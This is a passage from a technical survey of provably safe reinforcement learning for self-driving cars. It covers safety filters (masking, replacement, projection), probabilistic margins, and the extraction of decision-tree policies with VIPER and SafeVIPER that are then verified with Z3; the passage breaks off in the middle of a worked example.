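This method uses only the current traffic around the car, so it avoids the backward calculation over the combined states of all vehicles. According to Wang and Althoff, prediction time grows only linearly with the number of vehicles. They call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car causes no collision as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

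The guarantee also depends on the physical limits in the model. Krasowski and colleagues calculate the safe distance with the same braking rule as in the earlier two-car example, but assume a maximum braking rate of 11.5 m/s² for both cars and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, this gives 31 m instead of 80 m. If a wet road limits both cars to 5 m/s², the rule gives 60 m, so a gap of 31 m is no longer safe.

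### Collisions and goals on recorded highways

The traffic came from highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German highways. Krasowski and colleagues removed one vehicle from each scene, put the agent in its place and made the vehicle's final position the agent's goal. Each scene lasts about 12.5 seconds. They used 80 per cent of the scenes for training and the rest for testing. The other cars follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the agent, so the researchers did not count collisions the agent had not caused, such as another car hitting it from behind.

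The researchers trained four agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Two agents had a plain network and two had an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier time steps. One agent of each type trained with the filter and one without. They then tested all four agents with and without the filter. The table gives the result for the LSTM first, then the plain network.

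| Filter in training | Filter in use | Scenes with a collision | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.3% / 0.8% | 95.0% / 97.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% / 0% | 87.5% / 75.4% |
| No | Yes | 0% / 0% | about 87% / about 87% |
| Yes | No | 23% / 27% | 25% / 62% lower than in the first row |

Without the filter, agents still crashed in about 1% of scenes after training. At that rate, the crash penalty lowers the expected return by only about one point, while reaching the goal earns 100. With the filter, agents caused no collisions in training or testing and always kept the safe distance, which the human drivers in the recordings sometimes failed to do. The filtered agents' average speeds almost matched those of the human drivers.

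Filtering restricted exploration mainly at the start. The filtered agents began with about one lane change per scene and the unfiltered ones with about five, but both ended at about 0.2. The filtered agents needed one million training steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the program had to plan and check every possible action, not just the chosen one. Training with the filter therefore took about 16 times as much computing time.

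Agents that had trained freely reached the goal in 95 to 97 per cent of scenes without the filter, but in only 87 per cent with it on (third row of the table). This loss arises because the filter forbids some manoeuvres that would have reached the goal, not because of restricted exploration. The loss from restricted exploration is the difference between the second and third rows, which is close to zero for the LSTM and about 12 percentage points for the plain network. With only one agent per combination, some of those 12 points may be due to chance.

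Judging by these numbers, a car that trains in a simulator is better off with the filter added after training, because the agent drives at least as well and training takes far less computing time. Later highway studies examine this option in more detail. A car that learns on a real road needs the filter from the first step.

The last row shows a danger of filtering during training. Agents trained with the filter crashed in about a quarter of scenes when they drove without it, roughly twenty to thirty times as often as agents that never had one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the filtered agents had never experienced dangerous situations and their penalties. If the filter failed on the road, the car would therefore have little ability to avoid crashes by itself.

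### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to intervene, one of which is masking. Suppose a policy changes lanes to the left with probability 0.5, changes to the right with probability 0.3 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2. If the left change is unsafe, masking removes it and scales up the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so the car changes right with probability 0.6 and stays in its lane with probability 0.4.

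With replacement, the agent still picks the left change half the time, and the filter replaces that action. If the filter picks one of the two safe actions at random, the car changes right with probability 0.55 and stays in its lane with probability 0.45. If it always substitutes a fail-safe controller, that controller drives in half of these cases, and the learner collects a lot of data about this one response.

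Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. It needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous quantities such as acceleration. If the agent chooses 2 m/s² and the highest safe value is 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Every choice above the limit produces the same acceleration, so the agent collects many samples at the edge of the safe range and relatively few inside it. Krasowski and colleagues found that staying at the edge often leaves a smaller safe range at the next step, and that a few unsafe choices in a row can shrink it to almost nothing. Small numerical errors can also leave the projection without a solution.

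Wang and Althoff apply projection to whole trajectories. The agent proposes control inputs $u^{\text{RL}}_k$ for each time step $k$, and an optimizer looks for the inputs $u_k$ that minimize

$$\sum_k \lVert u_k-u^{\text{RL}}_k\rVert^2$$

while the car stays in the collision-free area and ends in an invariably safe state. They wanted continuous control because an agent with a short list of actions may never learn to drive as well as it could.

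After a replacement or projection, the executed action differs from the chosen one, and the designer has to decide which of them the learner should record. If it records the chosen action, the learner in effect trains in an altered world. With $\psi(\tilde a\mid s)$ for the probability that the filter substitutes action $\tilde a$, the transition probabilities become

$$P_\varphi(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe},\\[2pt] \sum_{\tilde a}\psi(\tilde a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

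When unsafe lane changes are blocked during training, attempting to swerve into an occupied lane only makes the car brake or stay where it is. The learner therefore has no incentive to avoid these attempts unless the designer penalizes every intervention.

Recording the executed action gives the learner correct information about the real world. But algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose all the actions in their data, which is false here because the filter chose some of them. Algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as TD3, do not need this assumption.

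Masking avoids the choice when the agent picks from a list, since the chosen and executed actions are the same. It does change the update, though. An algorithm that learns action values normally estimates the value of an action from the reward and the best action in the next state. With a mask, it considers only the safe ones:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\max_{a'\ \text{safe in}\ s'}Q(s',a').$$

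A wrong estimate of a forbidden action's value therefore cannot distort the estimates for permitted actions. For PPO, Krasowski and colleagues argue in their lane-changing study that masking leaves the update unchanged because the mask does not alter the probabilities of safe actions. However, those probabilities do change when they are rescaled to sum to one. PPO's update uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and after rescaling, this ratio also depends on the total probability the policy gives to safe actions.

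Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. All three methods used the same precomputed set of recoverable states. The researchers trained each of five learning algorithms with ten random seeds. The table shows average scores after training for three of these algorithms, from runs that recorded the action the agent chose and did not penalize interventions. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentages give the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

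| Algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

No filtered agent violated the safety condition. The unfiltered agents with continuous actions had violation rates above 0.9 and scored far worse than the filtered ones, so the filters helped these agents learn the task. But PPO with discrete actions did best without a filter. Replacement was the best method on average across the five algorithms, though no method was best in every case.

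The choice of which action to record mattered as much as the type of filter. When PPO with discrete actions recorded the replacement action instead of the one it had chosen, its score fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and the filter intervened at 82 per cent of steps. TD3 did slightly better with this change, which is consistent with TD3 being off-policy and PPO on-policy. Penalising interventions raised the score of PPO with continuous actions from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut interventions from 23 to 10 per cent, but it did not help TD3. Krasowski and colleagues recommend combining replacement with a penalty where possible.

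This ranking may not carry over to traffic, because a hovering drone doesn't share its space with other drivers. The two driving comparisons cited had conflicting results. In one, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In the other, masked agents reached their goals less often, perhaps because they had only three actions to choose from.

### Predictions instead of worst-case sets

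Calculating every legal movement other drivers could make is slow and leaves the car little room in dense traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) instead used a forecast of what other drivers would probably do to decide which actions to mask. Their car has to turn at a junction without signs or lights, and it can wait or set off with one of three accelerations.

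The forecast assumes that each approaching car keeps its current speed. The program adds a margin of 2 m around the expected position for detection errors, plus a further margin that grows with time. The researchers fitted this second margin to recorded prediction errors, aiming for six standard deviations. If the margins of two cars overlap before the turn is complete, the filter masks the action. The amount of computation grows with the number of cars multiplied by the number of time steps, whereas checking all joint actions would require computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

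Isele and colleagues trained one policy to make other cars brake as little as possible and another to keep as far from them as possible. Each trained on 20,000 simulated turns with no recorded collisions. After about 7,000 turns, the second policy had largely stopped passing within 10 m of other cars. It often waited a little longer in sparse traffic but took the first safe opening in dense traffic. A fixed rule with a larger margin performed much worse. A filter can therefore leave a policy enough freedom to learn useful behavior.

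The guarantee is much weaker, however. Isele and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average whatever the shape of its distribution. They count only errors in the dangerous direction, which they take to be half of the total. For $m$ cars and a margin of $\kappa$ standard deviations, the probability that at least one car leaves its margin is then at most

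$$\frac{m}{2\kappa^2}.$$

A margin of six standard deviations limits the risk to at most 1.4 per cent for one car and 5.6 per cent for four. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a million for a single car would require a margin of about 700 standard deviations. The true risk is probably far below these bounds, but proving that requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

The calculation also assumes that other drivers want to avoid a crash. In one example, Isele and colleagues assume that a driver will correct course by up to 8 m, and they add this to a margin of 15 m. They say the method does not cover adversarial drivers. Wang and Althoff object to forecasts of this kind in general, because real drivers may behave quite differently from the most likely prediction. Forecasts also do not remove excess caution. Isele and colleagues concede that their filter masks some actions they know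 to be safe, so the learned policies may not be the best possible.

### Widening the permitted range with measurements

Measuring disturbances instead of assuming the worst can also make a filter less cautious. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested this on a small real drone in a narrowing artificial canyon. Air from the rotors bounces off the walls and pushes the drone harder as the canyon narrows. A conventional filter assumes the worst disturbance everywhere, so it rejects most of the learner's actions near the narrow end.

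Their program instead measures the disturbance at each step as the difference between the drone's actual motion and a simple model's prediction. A regression model uses recent measurements to forecast the average disturbance over the next few steps and its standard deviation. The filter then assumes that the disturbance will stay within three standard deviations of that average, and calculates where the drone could end up. An action is safe if none of these states touches an obstacle and the drone could return from all of them to its present state. Moldovan and Abbeel had used a similar idea of return in their definition of safe exploration. If the action fails the test, a conventional controller takes over and the learner gets no training sample from that step.

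Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with each version of the filter. The version that assumed a fixed worst case was most restrictive in the canyon, where it classified an average of 25 per cent of actions as safe. The version that used measured disturbances classified 63 per cent as safe there, so the learner could train on more of its actions.

The gain comes with a weaker guarantee, because the bound no longer covers the worst case. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 lies outside three standard deviations. At the drone's 50 steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds for each direction of disturbance, though most are probably harmless. The experiment also does not show whether wider exploration produces better policies, because the learner was imitating the conventional controller rather than seeking reward by trial and error.

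The method suits quantities that a car can measure as it drives, such as road grip. It is less suited to the behavior of other drivers. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method does not handle a person suddenly pushing the drone, and a driver who abruptly cuts in poses much the same problem.

### Drivers who cut in

In 2026, Yan and colleagues tested filters against this kind of behaviour in the driving simulator CARLA. Some surrounding cars forced their way into another lane when the learning car came close. One of the filters was a 2018 design on which Krasowski, Wang and Althoff had based theirs. It goes through the actions from highest to lowest estimated value and executes the first safe one.

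On an ordinary two-lane road, the 2018 filter and the new one both prevented collisions on all test trips, while an agent with a cost budget avoided them on 96.9 per cent. When other cars forced their way in, the share of collision-free trips fell to 38.0 per cent with the 2018 filter and to about the same level with the cost budget, but only to 92.9 per cent with the new filter.

Most of this improvement came from rules that Yan and colleagues added to the older filter to better identify which cars matter. For example, a car near the line between two lanes counts as present in both. The added rules alone raised the share of collision-free trips to 87.5 per cent. The complete system also uses a more structured reward and up to 11 networks, each trained on a different selection of actions. When the filter rejects the first network's choice, the system switches to a network trained without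 that action, so the replacement is learned rather than random or fixed.

The new system also had no collisions during training in the adversarial two-lane setting, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.1 per cent of trips that ended in a collision after training. Conditions were easier than on a real highway because the learning car drove at no more than 10 m/s, the others started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the simulator supplied their exact positions. On a three-lane road, the system had no collisions in normal traffic, but it collided in 13.4 per cent of trips when other cars forced their way in, a case that a guarantee assuming legal driving does not cover.

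## Extracting a decision tree from a trained network

A safety filter has to run whenever the car drives. The alternative is to prove once, before the car drives, that the policy itself is safe, but this is hard for a large neural network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies the behaviour of a conventionally trained network into a decision tree. SafeVIPER later built on it for overtaking, and MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER did so for multiple agents.

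A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about single measurements, such as whether the gap ahead is below 40 m. Each question is a node, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds an action. Because every question compares one number with a threshold, the states that lead to the same leaf form a box. The policy takes the same action everywhere in that box, so a verification tool can handle it as a unit.

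Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani and colleagues used cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole balanced, to test a method that refits a tree at every learning step. After 200,000 runs, the method had reached a reward of 104 out of 200, while trees copied from a network reached 200.

### Why plain imitation fails

The obvious way to copy a network is behaviour cloning, which means recording the network (the teacher) as it drives and fitting a tree (the student) to predict its action in each recorded state. The recording contains only states that the teacher reaches. If the teacher always keeps to the middle of its lane, the data contain no examples of steering back from the edge. A student that drifts half a metre to one side is therefore more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

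Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors add up. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits. With $G$ for the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ for the teacher and $\hat\pi$ for the student,

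$$G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi^*)-T^2\epsilon .$$

The square appears because one early mistake can spoil every later step, and in some problems the loss does grow this fast. At ten decisions a second, 25 seconds of driving is 250 steps, so an error rate of one in a thousand allows a loss of up to 62.5 out of a possible 250.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects training examples from the student's own driving as well as the teacher's. The teacher drives first, and the algorithm fits a student to the recording. Then the student drives, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new student to all of them, and repeats. Each round therefore adds examples of the states that the current student's mistakes lead to. A human teacher would tire of this labeling, but a network can label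 millions of states with little computation.

If $\epsilon$ now stands for the error rate in the states the student itself visits, the guarantee becomes

$$G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi^*)-uT\epsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. Each replacement costs at most $u$ in the share $\epsilon$ of states where the two differ, and there are $T$ replacements. With $u=5$, the loss in the driving example is at most 1.25. But if a wrong action can cause a crash that forfeits the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is back at 62.5. DAgger's advantage thus depends on whether the teacher could still recover from the student's mistakes.

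Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track from which the kart can fall. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and a simple linear controller learned to predict it from a small image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data because the good laps were much alike and included no examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the controller trained with DAgger no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles because the expert it learned from always jumped from further away.

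Later theory complicates this account. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the teacher is no better than behaviour cloning in the worst case, which fits the case where $u$ is as large as $T$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that DAgger did better in many experiments, but suggests that the length of the run may not be the reason. For small extracted policies, the practical evidence favours DAgger. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 trees, linear rules and small networks to trained teachers, and DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. DAgger is still a standard remedy in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

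### Weighting the states that matter

DAgger counts all disagreements equally. In most states of a drive, though, a slightly different action makes almost no difference, while in a few it decides whether the car crashes. A small tree can't match the teacher everywhere, so it should spend its few questions on the second kind. VIPER finds these critical states with the teacher's own action values, in a loop of five steps:

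1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it reaches. In the first round the teacher drives, and afterwards the latest tree does.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight
$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time.
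5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in further tests.

Here $V$ and $Q$ are the teacher's state and action values, so the weight measures how much value a mistake could lose. Suppose that on an empty road, keeping the lane has a value of 10 and changing lanes 9.9, which makes the weight 0.1. With a car alongside, keeping the lane is still worth 10 but changing lanes is worth −50, so the weight is 60. The second state is drawn 600 times as often as the first, so an error there counts 600 times as much in training the tree.

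Every mistake in a given state carries the same weight. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and −50, the weight is 60 even when the tree only confuses the two good actions. The tree may then use some of its splits to separate those two, although the choice between them hardly matters.

Many training methods, including the policy-gradient methods described earlier, produce no action values. For networks trained this way, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. A state where the best action has probability 0.98 and the least likely 0.01 gets a weight of about $\ln 98$, or 4.6. This weight measures the teacher's confidence, which may be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. A network can give one action a probability near 1 even when the choice has few consequences.

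On Atari Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 and DAgger needed 7,967.

### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger, the general version of their method, which uses the same weights but can train other kinds of policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the students it produces satisfies

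$$G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi^*)-T\varepsilon_N-\tilde O(1),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted error, over all $N$ rounds, of the best policy of the permitted kind. The last term does not grow with $T$ except through logarithms. The factor $u$ has disappeared from the formula because the weights inside $\varepsilon_N$ now carry the cost of mistakes. If the student often errs in critical states, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is no better than DAgger's. If it errs only where little is at stake, the loss stays small even when other mistakes would be disastrous.

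The theorem assumes a convex training loss, roughly one with a single valley, so that a learner improving step by step cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Trees have no such loss, so VIPER fits them with CART, a heuristic, and the proof does not cover the resulting trees. One of the NIPS reviewers of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) asked how using heuristics affects the theorem.

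The theorem also requires the number of rounds $N$ to be of order $\ell_{\max}^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted error. For a 250-step game in which one mistake can lose a reward of 250, this is about four billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Atari Pong. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the expected total reward, so it allows rare failures, as a cost budget does.

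### Checking the extracted trees

Safety therefore has to come from a separate check of the finished tree. Bastani and colleagues' most complete check used a toy version of Pong, with a single paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall at the top. The ball bounces without friction, and the player loses if the paddle misses it. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position. The teacher network has 600 neurons, according to their slides, and the extracted tree has 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves). Both scored the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games.

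To prove that the tree never loses, they looked for an invariant. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically at 1 to 2 units per step. Let $Y_0$ be the set of states in which the ball is in the upper half and moving down. If the ball is always moving up again within 40 steps of a state in $Y_0$, the paddle must have hit it. The ball then bounces off the top and returns to $Y_0$, where the same argument applies, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

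The movement of ball and paddle follows a simple linear rule within each of a number of regions $S_i$. One rule applies while the ball flies freely and the tree moves the paddle left, for instance, and another when the ball hits a side wall. A trajectory $s_0,s_1,\dots$ obeys the rules at step $t$ if

$$\bigwedge_i\big(s_{t-1}\in S_i\;\Rightarrow\;s_t=\beta_i^{\top}s_{t-1}\big),$$

where the large symbol means that every condition in the list must hold. Bastani and colleagues gave these conditions to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They added that the ball starts in $Y_0$ and never moves up again within 40 steps. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the tree never loses.

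Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The error had not appeared in fifty perfect games. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found two remedies, which were to add a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, or to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained, and every check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail in this case, but they could not tell whether it failed in others.

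Lengthening the paddle makes the game easier but doesn't fix the faulty policy, and a NIPS reviewer asked why that was preferable to changing the policy. The equivalent for a car would be a wider road or better brakes. The added question is closer to what a car designer could do.

The other checks proved less. In cart-pole, a tree with three nodes can earn a perfect reward. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step run and with a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted a tree that provably brings the pole back to rest. Neither their tree nor its teacher did this, despite perfect rewards, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They had to extract another tree from a conventional controller with a stability guarantee, and proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree was stable in a small region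 around the balanced position.

They had no model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured how far the input can change before the tree picks a different action, which took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a network with the same inputs, a specialised tool called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This robustness matters if sensors are inaccurate, but it is little evidence of safety by itself, because a policy that never brakes is also perfectly robust.

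### An independent replication

Safe-RL-Team's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, a replication published under the original title, confirms that the method works on the small tasks. The extracted trees achieved perfect scores on cart-pole and toy Pong. Both of VIPER's changes to DAgger, the weighting and letting the teacher control the agent only in the first round, improved the results. The toy Pong tree was larger than the original, with up to 61 leaves according to the project's code page, *Viper*, and Z3 took about 38 seconds to check it. On Atari Pong, the new teacher network scored only 20.12 out of 21.

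The replication also uncovered an omission and an error in the paper. Bastani and colleagues did not give the paddle's speed. At one unit per step, no policy can reach every ball, and the replication's author calculated that the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5. The paper's formula for the rules of motion also joins its conditions with "or" instead of "and", an error a NIPS reviewer had already queried. A condition such as "if the state is in region 3, then rule 3 applies" is automatically true for a ball in region 5, so with "or" any movement would satisfy the formula and Z3 would always report a counterexample. Since Z3 reported none after the two repairs, the error was probably in the printed formula and not in the program.

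### Fidelity, readability and proof

An extracted tree can be faithful, readable or safe without having the other two properties, though people often praise these trees as all three at once.

Fidelity is how often the student picks the teacher's action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures it as the share of 20,000 held-out states in which the two agree. At ten decisions a second, a fidelity of 99 per cent means a disagreement every ten seconds on average, and its effect depends on where it happens. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of $T$. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in all but one of the states it visits but earns nothing, while a student that always walks right disagrees almost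 everywhere but earns a reward less than one point smaller than $T$ at the other end.

On harder tasks, extracted trees often score well below the networks they imitate. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees scored 164 on a simulated moon landing, compared with the network's 283, and 0.55 on a task of finding a key and opening a door, compared with 0.97. MoËT, a later method, did better than VIPER on both fidelity and reward, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But even perfect fidelity would not make a policy safe. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes how to convert a network into a tree that behaves identically. Such a tree contains every error the network had, so it still has to be verified separately.

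Readability depends mostly on size and on what the reader wants to know. Kohler and colleagues point out that node counts can mislead, because computing one action means following only one path through the tree. They measure this effort separately from the effort of reading the whole policy, and by the second measure a compact network can be easier than a tree. The trees in the 2026 fidelity example each have about 1,800 leaves and a depth of 15, so anyone can trace one decision through at most 15 questions, but hardly anyone could take in the whole tree. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a running robot had 9,757 nodes.

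Pruning can help by making trees smaller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut a tree for the moon landing task from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell from 237 to 206. Scores varied widely between runs, and Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better. In toy Pong, a person could read the tree to find the faulty region and add a question to correct it, but only Z3 had detected the fault in the first place.

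A proof covers every state in a stated model, but only for a stated length of time. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to prove that each keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any of the trees, and for 20 of them they found starting positions that lead to failure. One of these 20 had a nearly perfect average reward and passed a check of the first ten steps, the length Bastani and colleagues had used. It failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the problem.

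Turning a policy into a tree doesn't guarantee that it can be proved safe, either. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that the general problem is undecidable even for very simple dynamics, which means no algorithm can settle every case. When safety only has to be checked over a fixed time horizon, an algorithm can always settle it, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computing time probably grows exponentially in the worst cases.

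Every proof that a tree is safe also needs a model of what happens after each action. Bastani and colleagues considered this reasonable because such models exist for most robots, but two of the three NIPS reviewers doubted that the approach would carry over to more realistic problems. Physics provides only part of the model for a car. The ball in toy Pong bounces the same way every time, but other drivers do not follow a known linear rule. A proof therefore has to rest on assumptions about them, such as Wang and Althoff's assumption, made for their filter, that other drivers obey the law.

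## Extracting and proving a safe overtaking policy

The 2022 survey cited *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues, 2021) for its remark on extracting safe policies. The paper adapts VIPER, under the name SafeVIPER, to a highway where a car has to choose when to change lanes while overtaking two others. Three of SafeVIPER's four developers describe it again in *Safe and Reliable AI for Autonomous Systems* (Plinge, Kontes and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Mutschler, Münzenmayer and colleagues. They believe they were the first to apply VIPER and its verification to driving.

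All three cars start in the right-hand lane, with the slowest in front and the agent's car, the fastest, at the back. If the agent pulls out to pass both, the middle car may pull out too, so the agent has to pass both decisively or wait until the middle car has finished overtaking. The agent can brake, accelerate, change lanes to either side or do nothing. Two standard traffic models control the other cars. The intelligent driver model sets their speed, and MOBIL makes them change lanes when this reduces braking overall. Each run starts with random distances and speeds and lasts 40 time steps, or until a collision. The score is the distance the agent's car has travelled.

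### Training with safety distances

The first stage trains a neural network to keep a safety distance from other cars. Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes the training problem as a constrained Markov decision process, the framework also used for cost budgets. The car gets too close to others far more often than it crashes, so training can correct the network well before a collision. This eases the problem of rare events that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described, but the network can still cause a crash.

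The tree printed in the 2024 chapter comes from a network trained with PPO, which does not produce the action values that VIPER needs to compute its weights. Plinge and colleagues now propose a different teacher, SafeDQN, which does. One network estimates the future reward of each action, and a second estimates its future safety cost. The car takes the action with the highest score, which is the reward estimate minus the cost estimate times a weight learned during training. In five of six simulated scenarios, including turns at junctions and a roundabout, SafeDQN drove much more safely than the methods it was compared with. The exception was ordinary highway driving. Plinge and colleagues say that SafeVIPER also extends to roundabouts and junctions, but their results for extracted trees cover only overtaking.

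### Three additions to VIPER

Fraunhofer IIS mentions three safety extensions in the extraction stage without naming them. The algorithm in the 2024 chapter differs from VIPER in three ways:

1. **It stores critical runs.** Whenever the current tree violates a constraint, the algorithm copies that run into a second dataset. It trains each new tree on this whole dataset plus a sample of the ordinary data.
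2. **It tests each tree for violations.** A new tree becomes a candidate only if it passes a test without violating a constraint.
3. **It penalises violations in the final choice.** After training a fixed number of trees, the algorithm tests all candidates again and picks the one with the highest reward, after a large deduction for any violation.

The first addition makes up for a weakness of VIPER, which selects important states using the teacher's own estimate of how bad a mistake would be. If the teacher rates a dangerous state as harmless, VIPER rarely includes it in the training set. SafeVIPER keeps the state because a violation followed it. The teacher still provides the label, however, so the tree learns the right response only if the teacher's action is right.

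### How a copy can be safer than the original

According to the 2021 paper, the extracted tree is safer than the network trained for safety. This is surprising because the tree is a copy, but it has at least two possible explanations.

A small tree cannot reproduce every detail of the network, and this can remove some of the network's mistakes. Suppose the network brakes in 95 of 100 similar states and accelerates by mistake in the other five. A tree that puts all 100 states in one leaf brakes in all of them. The loss of detail can also remove a correct exception, so it helps only when the network's rare deviations are mostly errors.

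The other is selection, since the network comes from one training run while the tree is the best of many candidates. One could also train several networks and select the best, but Plinge and colleagues report no such comparison. Selection can also make a tree look safer than it is. If 50 trees each crash in one run in a hundred, about 18 of them will complete 100 test runs without a crash, although they are no safer than the rest.

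The 2024 experiment compares two networks, one trained normally and one trained with the safety distances. For each, it tests the network, a tree extracted with VIPER and a tree extracted with SafeVIPER. All six policies drive in the original traffic and in a harder version where the other cars change speed at random, and the whole experiment is repeated five times. The chapter shows the crash rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Plinge and colleagues say that their training method made crashes significantly rarer and reduced the score by less than 10 per cent. The improvement was larger in the harder traffic. In some repetitions, the method had no violations in either version, with scores of up to 1,358 in the original traffic.

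Each evaluation lasted 20,000 time steps, or 500 runs of 40 steps if there was no crash. By the $3/N$ rule from the first section, 500 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of 0.6 per cent, or about one in 170 overtaking manoeuvres, so any stronger claim about safety has to come from the proof.

### Turning the tree into a formula

For the proof, Plinge and colleagues follow Bastani and colleagues and write three sets of conditions. $S$ describes how the cars move, $P$ describes the tree, and $C$ describes a crash. The policy is safe if

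$$S\wedge P\;\Rightarrow\;\neg C,$$

which means that no crash can happen while the cars move as described and the agent follows the tree. As in the toy Pong check, Z3 looks for a counterexample, here a solution to $S\wedge P\wedge C$.

*GRIT* (2021), which uses decision trees to predict where other cars are heading, explains how to write a tree in this form. Each node $n$ gets a variable $N_n$ that is true if the decision passes through it. The variable of the top node is always true. If node $n$ contains the question $D_n$, its two branches are

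$$N_{\text{yes}}=N_n\wedge D_n,\qquad N_{\text{no}}=N_n\wedge\neg D_n,$$

and each leaf that is reached fixes the action. SafeVIPER's printed tree has 27 questions and 28 leaves, so it needs 55 such variables for each time step.

An example with a single question is small enough to check by hand. A car is closing on another at 10 m/s and decides once a second whether to brake. Braking cuts the closing speed by 5 m/s², and the car ahead keeps its speed. With $g_t$ for the gap in metres and $v_t$ for the closing speed after $t$ seconds, the conditions in $S$ are

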